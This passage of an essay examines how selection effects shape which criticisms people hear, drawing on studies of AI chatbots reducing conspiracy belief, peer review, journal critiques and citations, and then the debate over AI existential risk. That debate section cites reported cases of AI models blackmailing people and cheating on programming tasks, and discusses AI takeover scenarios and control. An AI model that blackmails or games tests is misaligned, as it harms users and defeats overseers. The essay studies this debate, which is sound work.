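These are old studies of political opinions, and a researcher may have professional reasons to read the hardest critic first. Still, a preference for weak objections would filter what a member reads even if nobody else was selecting anything. In the earlier example, the bee claim may face no strong objections, one or two. If a member would read almost any weak objection but has only a 30% chance of reading each strong one, and has found no strong objection, they should be 61% confident in the claim. If all that reading leads them to think they had an 80% chance of finding each strong objection, they will be 82% confident. Someone who never read critics would be less likely to make this mistake.

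### Conspiracy believers who had heard weak arguments

Recent research on conspiracy theories gives some evidence about people who have already heard weak objections outside the laboratory. It builds on two experiments from 2024 in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot. Compared with control groups, the conversations reduced belief by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 13 in the other, and the effect was still present two months later.

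In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why this works. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. The AI restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true, which averaged about 81. They then talked to the AI, which answered their particular reasons, and rated the sentence again. Study 1 used GPT-4 and Study 2 GPT-5.2.

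| Study | What participants received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Dialogue, after a warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
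| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | A single tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In Study 2, the standard dialogue reduced belief by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of the participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. About 5% of people left during the standard dialogue, more than in the other groups, but counting them as having unchanged beliefs hardly changed the result.

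In Study 1, only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The warning made no detectable difference, although people who know a speaker wants to persuade them have reason to ask what the speaker left out. Participants may have shown selection neglect, or they may have found the facts good enough on their own. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it may have missed a modest effect of the warning.

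Before the conversation in Study 2, participants said how far they agreed that "The arguments I've heard against this belief were weak or unconvincing." The effect of the dialogue was about 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement. Relative to the control group, belief would fall by about 16 points for someone whose agreement was one standard deviation below average, and by about 9 points for someone one standard deviation above.

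This is what inoculation would predict, but the evidence is thin. Costello and colleagues looked for the pattern after the fact, in one of a dozen such tests, and it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. The Bayes factor was 0.84, which means the data were about as probable without the difference as with it.

No one assigned participants to hear weak arguments, so if the pattern is real, it could have several causes. Costello and colleagues do not choose between them. The participants may have learned about the other side from poor sources, or they may tend to dismiss any evidence against their beliefs. Their beliefs may also be closer to the truth, so that the arguments against them really are weaker. Some conspiracies are real, and a person who believes in one should find the counterarguments unconvincing, including the AI's. Researchers cannot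 tell from the data whether a participant answered "weak" because the theory is partly true, which would be a good reason to resist the AI, or only because of a bad source.

Costello and colleagues found that people who called the counterarguments weak were about as likely as others to say they had seriously considered whether they might be wrong. This is slight evidence against the idea that these people had never thought about the matter.

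The dialogue's effect did not detectably depend on how many counterarguments people had already heard. Costello and colleagues measured this by averaging two answers, one about hearing many arguments against the belief and one about discussing it with people who disagreed. The dialogue reduced belief by about 14 points among people one standard deviation below the average on this measure and 12 among those one standard deviation above it. The Bayes factor was about 0.09, meaning the data were roughly eleven times as likely if there was no difference.

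They suggest that the arguments people meet in daily life are mostly general and scattered, while the AI answered each person's own reasons in detail. The effect may depend on whether an argument is new to the listener. The survey did not measure this, or ask whether anyone had refuted the arguments that participants remembered. McGuire's students always read the objection and the refutation together, but a person can hear many arguments against a conspiracy theory at family dinners without ever working out an answer to one.

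## Which criticisms get published, cited and read

Scholarly disagreements, unlike arguments at family dinners, leave records in surveys, referees' reports, journals and reference lists. These records give some idea of where objections get lost before they reach the community that ought to hear them.

### Who becomes a specialist

Trammell's doubters drop out partway through an argument. Other doubters never take up the subject at all, as may have happened in the philosophy of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 72.8% were atheists and 14.6% theists. But Skeptic Ink (2013), a blog, noted that only 20.87% of philosophers of religion were atheists, against 86.78% of other philosophers. (These two shares seem to leave out people who took neither side.)

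People cite the surveys for opposite purposes. Some take the atheist majority, still about 67% in 2020, as a sign that the case for God is weak. Reflections on What Matters' *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* rejects that inference as too quick. A writer at What's Wrong with the World (2009) preferred to trust the specialists, who know the arguments best, and concluded that most other philosophers are too confident in atheism. A writer at Skeptic Ink thought it more likely that the specialists chose the subject because they already believed. When philosophers argued in 2012 over whether to defer to the specialists, the main objection was again self-selection, together with motivated reasoning, according to exapologist's *Quick Links* (2012).

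For selection to explain the whole difference, a theist would have to be about 25 times as likely as an atheist to specialise in philosophy of religion. That is a large ratio, but few people want to spend a career on arguments they think are hopeless. Survey results that Skeptic Ink also quotes support the selection explanation. Most philosophers of religion were theists when they started, and more of them then moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism.

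The second finding is weaker than it looks. Suppose 80 of 100 newcomers are theists. If 10% of the theists lose their belief and 20% of the others gain it, eight people move away from theism and four move towards it, even though unbelievers were twice as likely as believers to change their minds. Testing whether expertise favours theism would require comparing the rates at which believers and unbelievers convert.

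Under either explanation, the field has few experts who want its central arguments to fail. If most bee toxicologists had entered the field because they already blamed pesticides, ten of them finding no fault in the bee paper would be weaker evidence that the paper is sound than we calculated earlier. But we can't learn from the surveys what objections the missing atheists would have raised, or whether they would have been any good.

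Some well-placed doubters of a finding are the researchers who produced it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a project that invited psychologists to state publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings. The project's website had about 4,700 page views and received plenty of praise on social media, but the first call brought in statements about only six studies, and seven more came later. Nobody knows how many visitors had doubts about their own work, so the low number does not prove that many kept quiet.

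### Who gets asked to criticise

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their own papers. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts that PLOS ONE handled in 2011 and 2012.

| Who reviewed the manuscript | Manuscripts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers the editor chose | 4,556 | 67% |
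| Some of each | 2,596 | 79% |
| Only reviewers the authors suggested | 762 | 89% |

Authors could also name reviewers they did not want. About a quarter did so, and editors nearly always complied. The few unwanted reviewers who did report gave harsher verdicts than the reviewers the editors chose themselves.

If both kinds of panel had received equally good papers and every rejection was deserved, the authors' nominees would have caught a third as many bad papers as the other panels (11% against 33%). That probably overstates the effect, because the two groups may have been reading somewhat different papers. When Acuna and colleagues compared reviewers of the same manuscript, the gap in recommendations was about two fifths smaller.

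An older study, *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006), avoids this problem because every paper in it had one reviewer suggested by its authors and one chosen by editors. Two raters scored the reviews of 100 submissions to medical journals without knowing who had picked each reviewer. The quality was almost the same, at 2.24 out of 5 for the authors' nominees and 2.34 for the editors'. But the authors' nominees recommended acceptance 47 times and rejection 10 times, while the editors' choices recommended acceptance 35 times and rejection 23 times. After the authors revised their papers, this difference in recommendations nearly disappeared.

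So the nominees seem to have written equally useful criticism but made more favorable recommendations. Readers looking for a paper's flaws may lose little by relying on a friendly reviewer's comments, but they should be wary of counting friendly recommendations. Editors may already give these recommendations less weight. At two of the three journals in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, the other reviewers' recommendations better predicted the final decision.

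None of these studies had an independent measure of which papers were sound. The kinder reviewers may sometimes have been right, perhaps because they understood the work better.

### What journals print

A critic can write to the journal after a paper is published, if the journal accepts critiques. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the policies of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 207 (63%) accepted critiques of their articles in some form, including all 15 in clinical medicine but only two in mathematics. Of the 123 that did not, 83 belonged to a publishing-ethics body whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication.

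Journals that accept critiques often keep them short. Where a policy set a word limit, the median was 1,000 words. Only a fifth of the options for submitting a critique had a definite deadline, and the median was 12 weeks after publication. The New England Journal of Medicine allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and the Lancet allowed 250 words within two. A toxicologist with three faults to report in 175 words will have to choose one, and will miss the deadline if the critique requires reanalysing the data.

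Hardwicke and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,066 research articles from 2018, all from journals that accept critiques. Of these, 39 (1.9%) had a critique linked from their web page. Some journals may print critiques without linking them, so the researchers also counted the critiques among the items they sampled and found about 5.9 for every 100 research articles.

The 39 articles had drawn 58 critiques, 51 of which contained no new data or analysis. Authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 of those replies (93%) they maintained that their conclusions stood. Only two critiques led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right, but authors defended their conclusions so often that a reader learns little from hearing that they consider an objection answered.

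An article may have no critique because it is sound. The journal may also have rejected critiques of it, or critics may have written on social media or in their own papers, and the study could not count any of these.

### What later papers cite

Published rebuttals can be cited far less often than the papers they criticize. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011) followed seven prominent fisheries papers from Nature or Science and the 24 rebuttals to them. Later papers cited the originals 2,982 times and the rebuttals 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). An original received 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal.

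*Is Something Fishy Going On?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) reports that the rebuttals it discusses did not slow citations of the original papers, and that only 5% of those citations were critical. Papers that cited no rebuttal accepted the original's claims, while those that cited one were mostly neutral. Some cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked. Rebuttals did better in less famous journals, where they averaged 7.2 pages, compared with 1.7 in more famous ones.

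Seven papers is a tiny sample, and all seven were among the most prominent in one field. Citations are also a crude measure of belief. One commenter on the Scholarly Kitchen's post said that people in their field stop citing a discredited paper and have no reason to cite its rebuttal either. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% mentioned the projection, so most of the citations did not endorse the part that critics had attacked.

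Larger studies disagree about how much criticism reduces a paper's citations. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) looked at 228 psychology papers whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. Citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) found that replications published as comments in the American Economic Review had no effect on citations of the original, even when they identified serious problems. The economists who wrote the comments often still disagreed with those they criticised about whether the original contribution held up.

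Even retraction only partly reduces citations. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared over 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of others and estimated that retraction cut citations by about 60%.

Criticism can also spread the idea it attacks. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles to see how scholars had received three publications exposing scientific myths. Of those articles, 468 affirmed the myth and 40 rejected it. All three myths had already spread widely, so the proportion of affirming articles may be lower for a new error.

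### A track for refutations

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, which have fewer ways to handle criticism than journals do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance and generally no way to attach a correction to it. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge critical papers by standards specific to such work, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it criticizes.

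Their examples show objections getting lost at several stages. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but posted this on Twitter and never wrote it up, saying the field would not value such a paper. A critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. In another case, critics reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

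Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because hardly anyone has studied the subject systematically. Their cases show that some objections fail to reach their audience, but not how often this happens. *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) makes a similar proposal, citing serious errors in the proofs of two published papers.

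The closest thing to the proposed track so far is the official track for reproducibility studies at the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the track grew out of a challenge that had run since 2018, and failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first pass review at a separate journal and that the work it tests date from 2025 or later.

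The new NeurIPS track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. They describe papers predicting that AI models would deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. These predictions followed from the assumption that each new model would train only on its predecessor's output. Anyone who reran the experiments would have confirmed the predictions, because critics objected to the assumption behind them. The track invites work on whether findings generalise, so it might accept a critique of this kind, but its 2025 cutoff excludes older work that people still build on.

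AI has also made it easier to look for faults. In July and August 2026, volunteers used coding agents to check papers accepted at ICML, another large conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, and that 23% of the papers had at least one claim that somebody falsified or contested. Some of those failures are probably the agents' mistakes, since separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Because volunteers picked the papers and an automated judge checked the reports (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026), the 23% figure is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong. It does show how many more objections appear when a thousand people look for them.

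### What spreads on social media

Critics without a journal or a conference often post online, where readers decide what others see by sharing it. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* covers 2.7 million posts by American politicians and news media on Facebook and Twitter. People were more likely to share posts about the opposing political side than about their own. Words referring to the opposing side increased sharing 4.8 times as much as negative emotional words did.

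*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* confirms that hostility towards the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement in 2024. But expressions of solidarity with one's own side predicted it better just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and again after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

Neither study measured the quality of arguments, so neither shows that people share their opponents' worst arguments more than their best. They probably do, since a silly argument is easier to attack. Suppose 10 of 100 objections to the bee paper are silly and people share each of those five times as often as each of the others. Silly objections would then make up about 36% of what a reader sees, even if nobody set out to create a weak man. How far this applies to scientists arguing about pesticides is unknown.

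### A rough detection probability

These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a serious fault in an ordinary paper is to be detected. The estimate requires the share of papers with a serious fault as well as the number of critiques, because most papers without a critique may be sound.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives some idea of that share. It describes attempts to replicate 274 published claims, of which 55% succeeded by the usual statistical test. Across thirteen ways of judging success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. If a failed replication counts as a serious fault, between 25% and 71% of claims have one. Dividing Hardwicke and colleagues' two counts by these shares gives the following.

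| Share of papers with a serious fault | Detection probability from linked critiques (1.9 per 100) | From all critiques (5.9 per 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 23% |
| 45% | 4% | 13% |
| 71% | 3% | 8% |

Treating every critique as strong and aimed at a different faulty paper inflates these numbers, while leaving out criticism published elsewhere lowers them. The two studies also covered different journals, and readers often can't tell that a result won't replicate unless they rerun the experiment. A detection probability of around 10% is therefore a guess, though 80% would be hard to reconcile with the counts.

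In the earlier example, finding no published critique would raise the probability of the bee claim from 51% to 52% if the detection probability was 3%, and to 58% if it was 23%. The detection probability must vary considerably between fields. In clinical medicine, 13% of articles had a linked critique, which would imply a detection probability of 28% if 45% of medical papers were faulty.

How much criticism people hear also varies by audience. The projection about fisheries in 2048 drew eleven rebuttals, so a specialist who followed the journals could hardly have missed them. The lead scientist later wrote a paper with many of the critics, in which they expected stocks to recover in half of the ecosystems they had studied closely. A 2010 newspaper story still said that people would eat fish stocks to extinction by 2050, without mentioning the rebuttals or the joint paper.

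## How people in the AI risk debate have read weak criticism

The disputed claim is that advanced AI is likely to end up with aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. No AI has yet been powerful enough to take control away from people, so nobody can check the claim against the outcome. Both sides have paid close attention to how badly their opponents argue, and at least one influential person changed his mind partly because of it.

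### Karnofsky and the silent experts

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped to lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) summarises how his view of AI risk changed, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his longer account.

In 2007 he met supporters of the institute Yudkowsky had founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought their worry about AI deserved more attention than it was getting, but felt unqualified to judge it. He gave the most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that a subject this important would have experts, and that if they said nothing, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

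This is the inference "if that were true I would have heard about it by now", applied to endorsements instead of objections, and it depends on whether the experts had looked. Suppose that experts who examine an argument publicly endorse it 80% of the time if it is sound and 5% of the time if it is not, and that experts who have not examined it never do. If there is a 90% chance that they have examined it, their silence has a likelihood ratio of

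(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.28 / 0.955 ≈ 0.29

and a reader who began at 50% should drop to 23%. If the chance is only 10%, the ratio is 0.92 and the reader should drop to 48%.

In 2011 Karnofsky began looking for the argument the experts might have in mind. MIRI seemed to assume that future AI systems would be agents, which act in the world to achieve goals. He thought they might instead be tools, which work out an answer and leave the user to decide what to do with it. None of the MIRI supporters he asked had a good explanation for expecting agents, while friends in technical fields often found the idea of tools intuitive. He concluded that he had probably found the missing counterargument, and published it in 2012 with his other criticisms of MIRI.

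Armstrong drew a conclusion from weak objections, while Karnofsky drew one here from weak replies to an objection. The replies came from whichever supporters he had talked to, who may not have been the best people to defend the assumption. Even if nobody could have defended it, that would have shown only that the objection was good, not that experts on AI agreed with it or were silent because of it.

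He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In the calculation above, this is like learning that the chance the experts had examined the argument was 10%, not 90%. It should have brought his confidence back to roughly where it would have been if he had never considered the experts' silence. It gave him no reason to be more confident than that, because an argument that experts have not examined may still be wrong.

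Karnofsky needed other evidence for that, and he found most of it in the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made much the same case as MIRI. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan the book. Instead, it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Many of the book's points seemed new to people in the field. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. Early in 2015, after hearing reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he decided that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments.

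The book's reception was a reasonable test of his theory, because experts who already had a strong objection would probably have voiced it once a prominent book gave them a reason to. But it was a poor test of whether any strong objection existed. Suppose there was a 30% chance that experts already had one, a 20% chance that one existed but nobody had worked it out, and a 50% chance that there was none.

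| Possibility | Before the book | Chance that no strong objection appears within a year | After the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts already have a strong objection | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| One exists, but nobody has worked it out | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| There is no strong objection | 50% | 100% | 72% |

On these figures, the reception nearly rules out the hidden objection Karnofsky suspected and slightly raises the probability of an undiscovered one.

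Karnofsky's own explanation for the experts' silence makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of an undiscovered objection. By 2015 he believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. If he was right, the critics who failed to persuade him were not experts on it either, and most had probably not given it much time. Their weak criticism was therefore less informative about whether a better objection existed.

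He had other reasons for changing his mind, including recent progress in AI and a higher opinion of effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's longer account also mentions that he heard some members' views through a colleague he shared a house with, who had closer ties to the community. He thought his social circle was a minor factor. In 2016 he said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind, but by then he was recommending AI risk to donors as an outstanding cause.

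### How hard anyone had looked

Four years later, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that the classic arguments had still received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers depended on them. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), very few sceptical experts had written out their disagreements point by point. Garfinkel had probably examined the arguments as carefully as almost anyone.

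Garfinkel had found several problems with the classic arguments. The scenarios often involve a sudden jump in the abilities of a single system, but if progress is gradual, smaller failures should give people some warning. Proponents stress that nobody can write down exactly what humans want, yet AI already learns many things that nobody can specify, such as how to recognise a face. Garfinkel also questioned the inference from "most possible AI systems would be dangerous" to "the one we build probably will be". Most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, but engineers do not choose a design at random.

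Some of these points have answers. For example, an AI could understand what people want and still not care about it. But they are much better objections than a newcomer is likely to raise, and they came from someone who supported work on AI safety and had taken the time to look for them. This suggests that the probability of detecting a good objection had been low, and that in earlier years it had meant little that nobody had found one.

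Garfinkel also noticed that the case for worrying about AI was changing. He did not find the older, better-developed arguments very convincing. He had more sympathy for the newer ones, though they often amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year. When a case changes like this, critics' failure to refute the old version is little evidence for the new one.

Some forecasters who put the risk well below MIRI's estimates make a stronger version of the complaint. They say that, as in Trammell's model, people who find the idea absurd move on to other things, while believers spend years on it. They point out that Christian apologists, Marxists and libertarians can also answer every common objection to their views, and sincerely feel that they are winning the argument. The same is true of biologists arguing with creationists, so the forecasters do not think the comparison proves the believers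 wrong.

They also point out that if somebody asked the people who left for their reasons, the reasons would probably be weak and believers would have good replies, but perhaps only because the leavers had spent so little time on the question. Suppose a strong objection exists, and a doubter has a 1% chance of finding it in an afternoon and a 40% chance in a year of full-time work. Twenty doubters with an afternoon each would all miss it 82% of the time, so their failure favours there being no strong objection by only 1.2 to 1. Five doubters with a year each would all miss it 8% of the time, so their failure would favour it by 13 to 1.

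Believers also tend to hear doubts one at a time, because different newcomers reject the argument for different reasons. Suppose ten newcomers raise ten unrelated doubts, any of which would refute the argument if correct, and a believer is 90% sure that each one is wrong. The believer wins every conversation, but by the believer's own estimates there is a 65% chance that at least one of the doubts is correct.

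Believers have replied that far more people have argued against AI risk than for it, even if each spent less time on the question, and that after decades of debate few important arguments can remain undiscovered. They add that researchers who build AI greatly outnumber those who worry about it, have an obvious motive to show that their work is safe, and would gladly publicise a decisive rebuttal. On this view, selection effects mean only that readers have to search a little longer for the best arguments on each side.

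The point about motive holds mainly for easy objections. If there were a short, decisive rebuttal that any competent AI researcher could see, somebody would have made it famous by now. But a researcher who thinks the whole subject is silly will not spend a year developing a harder objection. Garfinkel's experience also counts against the idea that decades of debate had left little to find. A longer search can find only objections that somebody has written down.

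### Objections that leave the claim alone

Sceptics have mostly made their case in newspapers, interviews and social media posts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that set out this case systematically, so they reconstructed three popular arguments as premises and conclusions.

One of them is the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. On this view, such talk stokes hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they see no evidence that talk of catastrophe caused the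 rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people worry. They add that more investment would not have to reduce work on present harms.

Even a sound version of the Distraction Argument would not be evidence against the claim that AI will have catastrophic aims, because people can pay too much attention to a real danger. The argument is about as likely to circulate, and to be sound, whether or not AI will have such aims, so refuting it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. People who believe the claim and count refuted objections as support for it should therefore not count this one.

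Critics often mix the two kinds of objection. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that focusing on extinction draws attention away from more important things, which is the Distraction Argument. In the same answer, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. That is an objection to the claim itself, and answering her point about attention does not address it.

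Swoboda and colleagues avoid making a weak man of the sceptics. They say that they chose the three arguments for their popularity, that other arguments exist, and that they do not attribute the full reconstructions to any particular person.

### Doubts without a specific objection

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

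Raymond Arnold, who comments as Raemon, became more convinced of the danger partly because critics' replies seemed to miss the point. In *The title is reasonable*, Arnold (2025) defended the book. He gave its title a 60% chance of being literally true and put the chance of catastrophic and irrecoverable results at 80%. He left the other 20% for luck and for mistakes in his picture of the situation. "Nobody has produced counterarguments that feel compelling", he wrote, "just 'maybe something else will happen?'" He thought the way people phrased their doubts nearly always suggested confusion or wishful thinking.

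If people would say hopeful things about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their hopeful remarks are no evidence either way. Arnold can reasonably ignore them, but he can't count them as evidence that AI is dangerous. He did list four counterarguments that he thought sophisticated enough to acknowledge, including the idea that people could get useful work out of moderately capable AI while keeping it under control.

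Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, raised a doubt in the comments that was harder to classify. Nanda thought it reasonable to put the risk above 20%, but not above 98%, which seemed to be the authors' position. When Arnold asked which part of the book was wrong, Nanda said the objection was not really to any specific argument. Many of the arguments might be right, but the subject was too complicated and the evidence too thin to support so much confidence.

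The reader of the bee paper responded similarly, rejecting no single step but still doubting the conclusion. "Maybe something else will happen" is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but it can be a good reason to put its probability at 60% instead of 98%, which Arnold's own figures allow for.

Part of the authors' confidence comes from their own search for a solution. According to the book's online supplement, which Arnold quotes, MIRI ran workshops at which mathematicians looked for a way to design an AI that would let people correct its mistakes, but nobody had a really good idea. This resembles the string theorists' argument from the lack of alternatives and has the same weakness. The authors concede this, saying that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

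### Choosing targets in the dispute over the book

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing a short book for the general public, so they had to choose which objections to answer. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, examined their choices in the chapter on why AI would kill us. The chapter responds to suggestions that AI might find humans useful, trade with us, keep some altered version of us, treat us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. Collier, who also worries about AI, thought some of the replies were good, but complained that people had made all five objections by 2008 and that Yudkowsky and Soares were still arguing with opponents who had bored them for decades.

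The book is therefore similar to the bee group's page of easy replies. How much that counts against it depends on how likely the authors were to include a good answer to a hard objection if they had one. They had a reason to leave things out, since people new to the subject still raise the objections of 2008, and they put many further replies in the online supplement. An expert who wants to know whether the authors can answer a hard objection should check the supplement before concluding anything from the lack of an answer in the book.

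Collier also had to choose a target, and she concentrated on the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until a single system exceeds all of humanity. She argued that the authors' case depended on this idea but that they barely defended it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025) that the case did not depend on it. MIRI had discussed the idea for years, but in the book's story the AI does not improve itself very much until it has already won. The authors wrote it that way to show that their case did not need an explosion.

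In the comments, Collier agreed that her wording had been too extreme and made a narrower objection. She argued that the authors set out to show that everyone will die, not just that everyone might, which requires the first dangerous AI to be so different from earlier ones that nothing people learn from those can save them. If progress is gradual, some of those lessons have a good chance of carrying over. Collier also doubted that intelligence alone would let an AI take over the world. Biologists had told her that the engineering in such stories would need many slow experiments.

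Somebody who read only the review and the reply would have seen one more objection fail. The critic gave a better version further down the page, after a defender challenged the first. A careless reader could easily record the exchange as a defeat for the objection, even though the critic had improved it in response.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they explain that they wanted to answer these critics but found no standard argument or text that the whole AI safety community accepted, so they responded to the book as the nearest thing to one. This is a fair way to choose, and they quote its authors at length. But Collier reports that most researchers in the field have important disagreements with MIRI. An essay that refuted the case for near-certain extinction would do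 little to change the view of somebody like Nanda, who thinks a risk above 20% is easy to defend.

Their main charge is that no evidence could count against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging delusions as what one would expect if AI had alien drives. When a model is friendly, they say its makers trained it to seem so. This sounds like the witch trials in which both a bad life and a good one counted as proof of guilt.

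Giving more weight to a model's bad behaviour than to its good behaviour need not be the same mistake. Suppose a model with alien drives behaves well in 95% of tests and a benign one in 99%. Bad behaviour then favours alien drives by 5 to 1, while good behaviour favours benign ones by only about 1.04 to 1. Friendliness is therefore weak evidence of benign drives, but it is still evidence. It could add up over millions of friendly conversations, though much less than if the conversations were independent, because the same training shaped the model's behaviour in all of them.

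Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu come close to the same fault. They say every item on the list is typical human behaviour, and so supports the view that AI has human-like drives. They also treat AI's general friendliness as a reason not to expect alien motives. If blackmail and kindness both support their theory, they need to say what would count against it.

### Pressure on sympathetic critics

Some of the best-informed critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agreed with the book that AI is dangerous, and people on their own side gave them reasons to keep quiet. Arnold asked readers to disagree where it mattered, but not to distance themselves from the book over small things. A commenter answered that small disagreements add up, and that people need to keep track of them. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quoted a writer who compared the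 critics to scientists quibbling about the speed of an asteroid while a colleague tries to warn the public. The writer wanted more reviewers to begin by saying that they were worried about the asteroid too.

Researchers who already worry about AI are the people most likely to spot a subtle flaw in the case for worrying. If they hold back criticism for the sake of the cause, which is understandable if a disaster is coming, such a flaw is less likely to be found.

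Readers may also learn about the critics mainly from someone who has already judged them. Mowshowitz went through many reviews, quoting several at length, and agreed that the authors were overconfident. Mowshowitz praised the psychologist Gary Marcus for concentrating on what mattered, but judged that one sceptic's arguments were not new and already had good answers, and said that future reactions would have to meet a higher standard to be mentioned. Anyone who follows the dispute only through such a survey relies on its writer to read the critics, as the laity Mill described relied on the clergy to read the heretics.

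In the comments under Arnold's post, Soares said he was sad that so many people in the community seemed to be refusing to promote the book because it did not do justice to their own unpublished schemes for setting AI systems against one another. Another commenter replied that this was not what they meant, and that they knew of nobody who had said it. If nobody had, Soares was attacking what Aikin and Casey call a hollow man.

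The critics could also misjudge their opponents. One commenter complained that the authors had never discussed whether an AI might spare humanity as part of a trade, then withdrew the remark after learning of a footnote. The commenter still thought the authors had not answered the best argument for survival, which is that keeping humans alive would take perhaps a billionth of an AI's resources, or much less. Soares replied that the AI would still need some reason to use those resources that way.

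The same commenter worried that intelligent readers would notice the book's weak arguments for the claim, treat them as a spot check, and dismiss the rest of the book. They would be right to trust the authors' other arguments less. But they would have learned nothing about arguments that other people had made independently, so they would be mistaken to conclude that the danger was imaginary.

### "Tools, not agents" and other tests by events

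People could settle by argument alone whether the book's case requires an intelligence explosion in which one AI outstrips everyone, because the answer depends on what the authors wrote. The claim that "AI will be a tool, not an agent" was partly a prediction, so people could wait to see whether it came true.

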